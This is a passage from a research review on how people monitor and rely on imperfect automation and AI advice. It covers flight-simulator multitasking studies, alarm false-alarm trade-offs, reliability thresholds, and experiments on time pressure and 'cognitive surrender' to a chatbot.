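Alami's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, also found that training reduced blind reliance on the AI's recommendations. Learning from the AI system's explanations in real time could be as effective as traditional guided training, both at improving performance and at matching people's trust to what the system could do. This would make training cheaper if it didn't require an instructor, but finding no difference between two methods is weaker evidence than showing that they are equivalent.

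In the model, training can help people find more errors per minute of checking, and it can correct their beliefs if they overestimate the AI's accuracy.

Neither change gives a busy operator more time or makes a low-priority task more important. In the alert experiment, the same people verified fewer alerts when their workload was higher. They presumably knew about as much about the system in both conditions, so ignorance of its false alerts can't be the main reason for the difference. With better training, people might check more at every level of workload but still check less when they are busy.

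Alami therefore also proposes designing AI systems that adapt to the operator's workload and the task's priority. For instance, a system could hold back its least certain alerts when the operator is busy, so that there are fewer false alerts to check. But it would also miss more real problems, and an operator who had stopped scanning the map would be unlikely to notice them.

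## Watching an automated gauge while flying: the flight-task experiments

Much of the evidence on how people supervise an automated system while doing other work comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a program from NASA's Langley Research Center that simulates some of a pilot's tasks on a single screen.

Three tasks run at the same time. In the steering task, which researchers call tracking, the person uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a small square. In the monitoring task, four gauges show the temperature and pressure of two engines, and the person must respond when a pointer leaves its normal range. In the fuel task, the person switches pumps on and off to keep two main tanks from running low. Some versions add radio messages.

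Software can take over any of these tasks, but experimenters have most often had it watch the gauges. The person is still responsible for noticing its mistakes. The pointers stay in view, so a check takes only a glance, but during that glance nobody is watching the circle. Experimenters can raise the workload by making the circle drift more often, without changing the gauges.

### Gauges alone, and gauges among other tasks

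Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments. For some people, the software caught a constant share of gauge malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. When people also had to steer and manage fuel, those whose software had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose software varied. When the gauges were their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the software's reliability varied.

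In their 2017 review, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian report that people in this study detected over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges themselves. People detected substantially fewer when the software monitored the gauges and they had the other two tasks to do.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of the two experiments, which had 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The software caught 14 of them at high reliability (87.5%) and 9 at low reliability (56.25%). When it caught one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press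 a key. People whose software varied in reliability caught more than 80% of these missed malfunctions after the fourth block. People whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer until the last 20 minutes, when the experimenters switched the software off. They then improved, but still did worse than the other group.

The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on "premature cognitive commitment". People form a fixed idea of a device when they first encounter it, and they hold that idea more firmly if the device behaves the same way next time. They are less likely to settle on a fixed idea of software whose reliability keeps changing.

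Among people whose automation had constant reliability, those with the worse software did not catch a significantly higher share of its failures. This is hard to explain as a sensible saving of effort, because people have much more reason to check the gauges when the software misses seven of 16 malfunctions than when it misses two. However, the experiment divided 24 people into four subgroups, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

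The instructions complicate the comparison between one task and three. During practice, the experimenters asked the 24 people to give all three tasks equal attention. They then told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the software would watch the gauges, though participants still had to supervise the software. Either the extra work or this instruction could explain why people with three tasks missed more failures than people who had only the gauges to watch. The instruction can't explain the gap between constant and varying automation, because both groups received it.

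### Missing failures without losing to the unaided baseline

Because the software corrected every malfunction it caught, the person and the software together dealt with a share of:

r + (1 − r) × d

Here r is the software's reliability and d is the share of its failures that the person catches. This is the earlier formula for assisted accuracy with h1 equal to 1 and h0 equal to d.

Suppose people working by hand catch 70% of malfunctions, or about 11 in 16. Software that catches 14 in 16 beats this even if the person never looks at the gauges. If the software catches only 9 in 16, the person has to catch at least 31% of the remaining malfunctions for the pair to match unaided work. If unaided people catch 80%, this minimum rises to 54%. People can therefore become much worse at catching malfunctions while the pair still catches more than unaided people would. But if the software stops working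 altogether, the person has to catch everything, and more malfunctions are missed than in unaided work.

People can also apply the attention they save to other tasks. In another experiment in the 1992 report, also with 24 people, software took over one task at a time for ten minutes. Steering improved when the software handled the gauges or the fuel, although such benefits generally shrank with practice.

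### Reliability, rare failures and trust

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. When the system was more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it worse. They also monitored worse when they had more experience with the system and when the displays took more thought to read. Bailey's 2004 dissertation on the same two studies, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also reports that people who said they trusted automation more monitored worse overall.

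A more reliable system fails less often, and rare events are hard for anyone to spot. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected a much larger share of signals when the signals appeared more often. Higher reliability could therefore raise trust and separately lower detection, without trust making people careless. *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018) supports this explanation. In that experiment with the task battery, people monitored worse with software that was 90% reliable than with software that was 50% reliable, while trust seemed to have little effect.

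Reliability does not always affect how well people monitor automation, either. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They caught about the same share of failures on each display and looked at each for almost the same amount of time, perhaps because they judged the system as a whole. High workload made them worse at catching failures. They also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

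Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people may also monitor poorly because their minds wander when software takes over. They describe a flight simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not need to interact with the system. Mind wandering is unlikely to be the main explanation for the results of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, since people who had only the gauges to watch had the dullest job and caught failures very efficiently. It may matter more on long, uneventful shifts.

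### Why an instruction to put one task first may do little

Several researchers have used the task battery to test whether people follow the priorities they are given. *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (2016), by Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, tests a model in which people with too many tasks to do at once switch to the most attractive one. In this model, a task is more attractive if it is easy, important, interesting or hard to ignore, and telling people to prioritize it changes only its importance. A person who knows that the gauges matter most may still keep steering because the circle is always moving, while a faulty gauge is easy to overlook.

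In *Workload overload modeling*, Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2014) let people switch freely among four tasks in the battery. Sato and colleagues count this among several experiments in which priority had a minimal effect. But in the first experiment of a dissertation on the same subject, Gutzwiller found that both difficulty and priority influenced switching.

Sato and colleagues suspect that the results were weak because experimenters told people to put steering first, or to treat all tasks equally, without saying how well they should steer. Someone who hears only that steering matters most can't tell whether they are steering well enough to look at the gauges. Other researchers have suggested that the effect depends on how important the person considers the task, whatever the experimenter says.

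In *Different difficulty manipulations interact differently with task emphasis* (1982), Gopher, Brickner and Navon avoided the vagueness by giving each person a number to aim for. Six young men steered and typed letters at the same time. The screen continuously showed how well each man was steering, and a line marked the level he was supposed to reach. The experimenters set this level from his baseline performance. At a priority of 70%, he had to steer better than he had in the worst 70% of that baseline, and at 30%, better than in the worst 30%. Moving the line had a large effect on performance in both tasks, although the tasks stayed the same.

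### Steering targets and unreliable alerts

Sato and colleagues adapted this method in 2022 to study how people supervise automation. They recruited 40 students and analyzed data from 34, excluding six because of eye-tracker problems, illness or very poor monitoring. Each student steered, managed fuel and responded to alerts about the gauges. The system never missed a problem, but each 20-minute block had 28 real alerts and 12 false ones, so the alerts were 70% reliable.

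When a red light came on, the student had to acknowledge it and also correct the gauge if its pointer had really gone out of range. The light looked the same either way, so the student had to check the gauge to respond correctly.

All students did one block with easy steering and one with hard steering, in which the circle was pushed off course twice as often. The experimenters set priority by giving half of the students a demanding steering target and the other half a lenient one. Each student's target was their average steering error in practice, minus one standard deviation in the "tracking priority" group and plus one in the "equal priority" group. If a student's average error was 30 with a standard deviation of 5, for example, the target would be 25 in the first group and 35 in the second. The "equal priority" students could therefore steer worse than they had in practice and still meet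 their target, which would leave them more attention for the gauges and the fuel.

The table shows the average results. The two columns on steering difficulty combine both groups, and the two on priority combine both levels of difficulty.

| Measure | Easy steering | Hard steering | Equal priority | Tracking priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at steering | 32% | 46% | 27% | 51% |
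| Share of time looking at gauges | 13% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Share of time looking at fuel | 45% | 36% | 50% | 31% |
| Response time, real alerts | 2.83 s | 3.34 s | 2.42 s | 3.75 s |
| Response time, false alerts | 3.09 s | 3.62 s | 2.48 s | 4.24 s |
| Errors on real alerts | 6% | 9% | 3% | 11% |

Hard steering and a demanding steering target both made people look at the gauges less, respond more slowly and make more errors on real alerts. The target had the larger effect. It added 1.3 seconds to the response time for real alerts and eight percentage points to the error rate, while hard steering added 0.5 seconds and three points. Priority can therefore change how people supervise automation when the instruction is precise enough. These results don't establish whether priority generally matters more than workload, because a harder steering task or a less demanding target could have reversed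 the order.

The targets seem to have shifted the students' steering in the intended direction, but the students did not match them exactly. When steering was easy, both groups steered better than their targets. When it was hard, the tracking-priority group fell far short of its target, though it still steered better on average than the other group.

Students made no more errors on false alerts when steering was hard, and the data favored the conclusion that load had no effect on these errors. Hard steering did make students slower and worse at dealing with real problems, so their performance declined without a rise in overreliance. An experiment that measured only errors on false alerts would have found no harm from the extra load.

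The design may also understate the harm. Sato and colleagues left out problems that the alerts missed, because an earlier experiment had found no difference between misses and false alarms in performance or trust. But in the study with three automated displays, people overlooked misses far more often than false alarms. Students who spent only a tenth of their time looking at the gauges would probably have overlooked many misses too. The experiment also had no condition without the alerts, so it can't show whether students would have done better unaided.

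### Does looking less lead to less trust?

Research on workload suggests that people can check an automated system less even when they trust it less. In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (2018), Karpinsky and colleagues found that when steering was harder, people trusted a 70% reliable alert system less and also looked less at the gauges it monitored.

Karpinsky and colleagues tested whether higher workload made people look away by lowering their trust. Their statistical analysis supported this explanation in their first experiment but not in their second. It would also be odd for distrust to make people check less, since it is normally a reason to check more. People might still check less if they had decided that the alerts weren't worth bothering with.

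Sato and colleagues propose that cause and effect run in the opposite direction. In their account, when steering is hard, people spend more time looking at it and see less of what the alert system does. With less information, they misjudge how reliable the system is and trust it less. Trust and checking then fall together only because both depend on how much attention the person can spare.

This explanation needs a further assumption, because having less information makes an estimate less certain but not necessarily lower. A student who examined all 40 alerts in a block would typically estimate the system's reliability to within about 7 percentage points of the true 70%, while one who examined only ten would be off by about 14 points in either direction. Trust would fall only if people started out skeptical and needed to see good results to change their minds, or if they remembered false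 alerts better than real ones. People who started with high expectations would keep more of their trust by checking less, because they would see fewer errors.

The results on trust don't fit the explanation well either. Sato and colleagues expected hard steering to lower trust more in the tracking-priority group than in the equal-priority group, but they found the reverse. On a scale from 5 to 60 that measured trust in the system's performance, the equal-priority group's average fell from 45.5 with easy steering to 40.4 with hard steering. The tracking-priority group, whose students looked at the gauges least, averaged 42.8 in both cases.

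Sato and colleagues suggest that putting steering first kept the students from shifting their attention to the alert system, so they couldn't observe it well enough to judge it. If they saw too little of it at either level of difficulty, that could explain why their trust didn't change. But the eye-tracking data didn't clearly show that hard steering affected the two groups' gaze differently, and the researchers proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

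The evidence for the difference in trust is also fairly weak. Assuming that load affected the two groups differently makes the data only about 3.5 times as likely as assuming that it didn't. Another part of the same questionnaire, on whether people understood how the system worked, showed lower trust under load but no clear difference between the groups. A second trust questionnaire showed no clear effect of load or priority.

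Risk may also change how workload affects trust. Sato, Yamani and colleagues titled their 2019 paper *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, but the 2022 paper cites it as showing that workload lowers trust only when people perceive a high risk. These descriptions conflict, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

The link between trust and checking seems to depend on whether the system's reliability or the person's workload has changed. When Bailey and Scerbo made the system more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less. But when Karpinsky and colleagues made another task harder, people looked at the system less even though they also trusted it less. An employer who notices that staff have stopped checking therefore can't assume that they trust the system too much. Alami and colleagues' drone operators, for example, may just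 have been too busy to verify alerts.

### Army aviators choose what to hand over

Most of these experiments used students or other people without flight training, and the experimenters decided which task to automate. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators used a version of the battery with four tasks, including radio communications, and could themselves hand any task to the software at any time. If their performance on a task dropped too low, the software prompted them to hand it over. They completed four trials of about five minutes each. The software was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

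The aviators handed the fuel task over to automation on their own initiative in 59 of 68 trials, steering in 51, communications in 25 and the gauges in 24. They mostly gave up the tasks that needed continuous adjustment. The earlier experiments had usually automated the gauges and left people to steer, so their participants had to supervise software on a task that these aviators often preferred to do themselves.

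How much the aviators said they trusted automation did not predict how much they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was higher, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. Since prompts came when an aviator was already doing badly on a task, accepting one under pressure may have been a good decision. Aviators scored about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time they used the software, but they chose when to use it, so part of this difference could come from when and where they did so.

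The software's reliability made no significant difference to how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered even 70% reliability good enough. Five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference, and with 17 people the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Using the software did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that the aviators kept monitoring it. If so, handing over a task reduced the manual work more than the attention it required. But the researchers did not analyze the eye movements they had recorded, and an aviator who had stopped looking at the automated task might also have reported a high workload because of the other three tasks. The study therefore measures reliance well but does not establish how much the aviators checked the software.

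All four of the aviators' tasks were on one screen, so checking one took only a short eye movement. Operators who supervise several systems may have to turn away from their current task to look at another display. *Effects of Task Priority and Difficulty in Multitasking Across Screens* (2026) examines how priority and difficulty together influence when operators switch between supervisory tasks on separate displays.

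## Alarms that are often wrong, used by busy operators

In the flight simulators, the experimenters decided how often an alert would be wrong. The designer of a real alarm system can only choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Sensors are noisy, so a healthy engine sometimes gives a worrying reading and a failing one sometimes gives a normal reading. Lowering the threshold catches more problems but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed problems and false alarms requires a better detector.

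### Why most alerts are false when problems are rare

Suppose a sensor's readings average 0 when all is well and 3 when there is a problem, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With the threshold at 1, the alarm catches 97.7% of problems and also sounds in 15.9% of normal cases. With the threshold at 2, it catches 84.1% and sounds in 2.3% of normal cases. Over 10,000 readings, this gives:

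| Problems | Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 4,886 | 114 | 793 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 4,207 | 793 | 114 | 97% |
| 100 | 1 | 98 | 2 | 1,571 | 6% |
| 100 | 2 | 84 | 16 | 225 | 27% |

The detector is equally good in all four rows. When only one reading in 100 comes from a real problem, most alerts are false at either threshold because there are so many normal readings to misjudge. In experiments for *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied the share of alerts that were real from 10% to 90% by changing only how common problems were.

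In the rare case, raising the threshold removes 1,346 false alarms, but the alarm misses 14 more problems. A designer who thinks a missed problem is worse than 100 false alarms will keep the threshold low, as most designers do. But this reasoning assumes that people respond to alarms in the same way however many false ones they have already had.

### Ignored alerts and watched gauges

Joachim Meyer distinguished between what operators do when an alarm sounds and what they do while it is silent. In theory, false alarms make people slower to act on alerts, and misses make them keep watching the raw data, which takes attention from other work.

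*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 39 student pilots, who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that the researchers rated 60% reliable. Over ten failures, one of these imperfect alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew which error to expect. Workload was high when a system failed while the pilot was inspecting a target.

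| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures caught, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

At low workload, even the poor alarms more than halved the response time, and nobody missed a failure. At high workload, pilots with a poor alarm caught far fewer failures than pilots with no alarm. Both groups had the same tasks and workload, so this comparison has the unaided baseline that the experiment by Alami and colleagues lacked. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had about ten pilots, with ten failures per pilot.

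The worst result came from busy pilots using the alarm with mostly false alarms, who were slow to check its alerts. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for those with the perfect alarm, and then spent about seven seconds longer examining the gauges before responding. Since a failure lasted only 30 seconds, checking late could mean missing it altogether. Overreliance can't explain this result, because the alarm missed only one failure in ten. A pilot who obeyed every alert would have caught about 90% of failures.

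The alarm whose errors were mostly misses caused a different problem. Pilots using it looked at the gauges 18.6% of the time in quiet periods, compared with 13% for pilots with no alarm. They also seemed to spot fewer targets, although that difference was only marginally significant.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms and misses more cleanly. Thirty-two students steered with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read, and the instructions gave both tasks equal priority. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. The study compared two alarms that were each right in 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials, while the other never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures.

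Students whose alarm gave false alarms were worse than unaided students at telling failures from normal readings, and took 1.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.8 for unaided students. Students whose alarm missed failures did not differ significantly from unaided students on either measure. They overlooked only 5% of the failures their alarm missed, while the false-alarm group accepted 35% of its false alarms. In the earlier study with three automated displays, people overlooked misses much more often than false alarms. But Dixon and colleagues had warned their students about the misses, which were so frequent that ignoring the gauge would have been foolish.

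False alarms also seemed to make students watch the gauge while the alarm was silent, although this alarm never missed a failure. Their steering suffered even before any alert in a trial. One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms reduce their trust in the whole system.

But a low threshold is sometimes the better choice. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots steered while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports that the pilots did better on both tasks when the alarm made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each. The alarm that did so much harm in the gauge experiment sounded in nine out of ten trials, so its alerts contained almost no information. False alarms probably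 do less harm when they are less frequent and operators can tell at a glance whether an alert is real.

### Checking prevents ignored alarms until people are busy

To study false alarms, Manzey and colleagues tested 256 people in four versions of a simulated control room. In the first version, people could not check the alerts. When half or fewer of the alerts were real, most participants ignored many of them.

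Ignoring all alerts can make sense if nearly all are false, but people in such experiments often respond to roughly the share they believe to be real. If 70% of alerts are real and someone responds to a random 70%, they make the right choice 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time if they responded to every alert.

In the second version, people could check an alert against other data, which took time from another task, and they ignored far fewer alerts. This benefit persisted in the third version, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, the experimenters added another task, and Schuler reports that people ignored more alerts as a result, so the extra workload reduced the benefit of being able to check. Alami and colleagues' drone operators also verified fewer alerts when they were busy, but they relied on the system more. Busy people who stop checking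 can therefore either obey false alerts or dismiss real ones.

Schuler also combined results from experiments in which people had a second task. People checked more when the alarm's alerts or silences were less trustworthy, so a second task doesn't stop them from adjusting to the alarm's quality.

### Is an alarm worse than nothing below 70%?

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability below which an aid stops helping. They collected 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid, from 20 studies (by Schuler's count). Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, though a few extreme cases scored 2 or −2. The scores rose with reliability, which explained 41% of their variation, and the fitted line crossed zero at 70% reliability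 (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). People with poor aids tended to keep up their performance on other tasks, so the harm fell mainly on the task the aid was meant to support.

Researchers have since cited 70% as a general threshold, but there is little evidence for it. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management* (2012). They kept the same criteria for including studies, but dropped several, mostly because these didn't compare a particular aid directly with working unaided, and added three others. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, because statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossover at 65%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

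Only nine of the 34 comparisons favored working without the aid. All nine came from two studies by the same research group, which used similar flight tasks in both. One was the published version of the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without these two studies, there would be no crossover to estimate.

Rein and colleagues' data also suggest that workload matters. People with a single task did better with the aid in all 19 comparisons, even when it was only 67% reliable. All nine negative results came from people with several tasks. This fits the drone experiment, where poor alarms did harm only at high workload. However, seven of the nine also came from aids less than 70% reliable, and all nine came from one laboratory, so these data can't isolate the effect of multitasking.

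Another problem is how to define "reliability". By the measure in the table of thresholds above, an alarm that never sounded would be right 99% of the time when problems are rare. Rein and colleagues ran into this with Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was well above the crossover if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and below the crossover's whole confidence interval if they counted none. They also found no dependable link between the share of alerts that were real and the benefit to users, so that measure didn't provide a threshold either.

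Under the formula for break-even accuracy, no single figure could apply to every task. Suppose people get 90% right when the aid is right and 40% right when it is wrong. If they get 60% right alone, the aid breaks even at 40% accuracy. If they get 85% right alone, it breaks even at 90%. A threshold of 70% averages over tasks of very different difficulty.

### Two tests on either side of the figure

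In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested alarms close to the supposed threshold. Sixty-five engineering students steered, managed fuel and watched gauges. Four groups had an alarm that signaled between 68.75% and 93.75% of gauge malfunctions and never gave a false alarm. A fifth group had no alarm.

Even students with the worst alarm caught more malfunctions than students without one. But they eventually spent as much time looking at the gauges as the unaided group, so the alarm freed no attention for their other tasks, and they lost their early advantage in steering. Someone who measured only accuracy on the gauges would have judged the alarm a clear success. An alarm with the same reliability but many false alarms might well have done worse.

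*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, the 2025 study of shape classification, tested advice with reliability well below 70%. In each of two experiments, 36 students chose between two categories, either alone or with advice that was right 82% or 50% of the time. In the second experiment, the 50% advice, which was no better than a coin toss, made people slower than working alone but not significantly less accurate. The 82% advice improved accuracy on difficult shapes and made no significant difference on easy ones.

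These students had nothing else to do and could see the shape for up to two seconds, so they had time to disregard bad advice. If they had also had another task, disregarding bad advice would have left less time for it. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the better aid was wrong. They took these scores to mean the students weren't engaged, but students who relied too much on the aid would also score badly, so the exclusions may have hidden some of the harm.

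### How people learn how reliable an aid is

An operator has to know which alarms are reliable to decide which to heed. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with an automated adviser. After every decision, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next advice would be right. When the adviser's reliability changed without warning, their estimates moved towards the true value but lagged behind it. The most recent result strongly affected their estimates.

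In one of the models that Strickland and colleagues compared, a person's estimate of the system's accuracy moves part of the way towards 100% after each correct answer and towards 0% after each error. If it moves a tenth of the distance each time, one error lowers an estimate of 90% to 81%, and it takes about six correct answers in a row to recover. An operator who learns this way could become wary of a good system after a short run of errors.

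The students had only one task. Strickland and colleagues suggest such models could help predict changes in workload, but the experiments didn't vary it. High workload could plausibly slow learning, because a busy operator who dismisses an alert without checking it may never find out whether it was real.

In a study by Onnasch and colleagues, students who had three tasks to do estimated the reliability of the two less reliable alarms quite accurately, at 67% and 72% when the true figures were 69% and 75%. They underestimated the two more reliable alarms, rating the best at 87% instead of 94%. Having three tasks therefore didn't prevent them from forming a reasonable estimate, but these alarms made only one kind of error and their reliability never changed.

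## Deadlines: reasoning with a chatbot and estimating tumour cells

People with several tasks skip checks partly because each check takes attention from something else. A deadline can also make someone with a single task skip checks, by leaving too little time for them. But it also leaves less time to do the task without the AI, so a deadline could make AI advice either more or less useful.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

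Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. For example, people might be told that a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together and that the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, then asked for the price of the pen. Many people think of 20 cents, but then the notebook alone would cost $2.20. The right answer is 10 cents.

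A chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, appeared next to each puzzle, and people could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It added a short explanation to every answer. The screen showed everything people needed to check its answers.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory worked without a time limit. The 121 people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The other 238, who could use it, solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny.

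When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If it made a difference only on the 52.8% of puzzles where people consulted the chatbot, it lowered accuracy on those puzzles by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. So of the roughly 80 wrong answers people adopted in every 100 such consultations, only about 27 replaced what would have been a right answer.

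People with the chatbot still did better overall than people working alone. They solved about 51% of the puzzles, and the chatbot alone would have solved about 50%. Break-even accuracy was only about 36% because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so they had more to gain from right advice than to lose from wrong advice.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. People who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it, whether or not they face a deadline.

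### What the 30-second limit changed

In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, randomly placed, which they had to solve alone. Of these participants, 228 had a 30-second countdown for each puzzle, and Shaw and Nave counted late answers as wrong. The other 257 had no time limit.

| Measure | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles for which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
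| Right advice followed, when opened | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, when opened | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy with access to the chatbot | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The time limit lowered accuracy by 13 or 14 points with and without the chatbot. People with the limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than people with no limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often.

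When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, they found that with the timer, people corrected the chatbot's wrong answers in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without it. Most of the lost corrections were replaced by cases in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. These rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%, while acceptance of wrong advice rose by only about 4 points. Orland (2026), in *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reported the 12-point drop in corrections, which is easy to misread as an equal rise in deference to the chatbot.

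Shaw and Nave write that time pressure increased cognitive surrender, and report an odds ratio of 3.19. The ratio compares accepting a wrong answer with successfully correcting it, so it rises when more corrections fail, even if acceptance barely changes. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

The data don't rule out an effect of the deadline on deference. The pooled analysis implies that people under the limit accepted wrong advice in 80% of cases, but the second experiment's results give 72.3%. Late answers may explain the gap. Someone who typed a question to the chatbot and then ran out of time neither followed its advice nor chose to override it. If the lower figure counts such cases as not following, it understates how often people who answered in time accepted wrong advice. Late answers could also explain why people seemed to follow right advice less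 under the limit, which would otherwise be odd. Even without this problem, the experiment was too small to exclude a rise of a few percentage points in deference.

### Why break-even accuracy fell

Shaw and Nave report accuracy for right and wrong advice separately for the 315 people who opened the chatbot at least twice. Without a limit, these frequent users solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With 30 seconds, they solved 71.3% and 12.1%. Taking everyone's accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot as the unaided baseline gives:

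no limit: (0.469 − 0.204) / (0.800 − 0.204) ≈ 0.44

30 seconds: (0.326 − 0.121) / (0.713 − 0.121) ≈ 0.35

The time limit lowered frequent users' accuracy by 8 to 9 points for both kinds of advice, but it lowered unaided accuracy by 14 points. A less accurate chatbot could therefore still help under the limit. If the chatbot had been right 40% of the time, frequent users would have been less accurate than unaided people when there was no limit but more accurate when there was one, even though the limit made them worse at dealing with its errors.

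In the model by Huang and colleagues, a limit on effort raised the strong checker's break-even accuracy, assuming that unaided accuracy stayed the same. But Shaw and Nave found that unaided accuracy fell by almost a third under the deadline.

However, the frequent users chose to use the chatbot, and the baseline includes people who hardly used it. Frequent users trusted AI more than the others and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so they may also have been worse at solving the puzzles alone. If their unaided accuracy without the time limit was 40%, their break-even accuracy was about 33%, not 44%. The limit may also have affected who became a frequent user.

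The baseline is also imprecise because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Based on its 95% confidence interval alone, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 34% to 55% without the time limit, and from 24% to 45% with it. These ranges overlap, so the drop from 44% to 35% could be partly or wholly due to chance.

Counting everyone avoids self-selection. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 5.0 points without a time limit and by 6.3 points with one, which is practically the same. The deadline evidently didn't make the chatbot harmful overall, but there is only weak evidence that it made the chatbot more useful.

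### Paying for right answers, with feedback

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 238 of 450 people 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These people overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't just become suspicious of all its advice.

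Payment raises the stakes, while feedback shows people that the chatbot makes mistakes. In the model, either could increase checking, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, with a chatbot that was usually wrong. Payment raised accuracy there from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% for people without AI.

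Payment and feedback helped people even more when they worked alone. Without the chatbot, people who had both were 64.2% accurate, compared with 42.4% for people who had neither. With the chatbot, the figures were 63.3% and 49.6%. The chatbot therefore raised accuracy by about 7 points among people who had neither and made practically no difference among people who had both.

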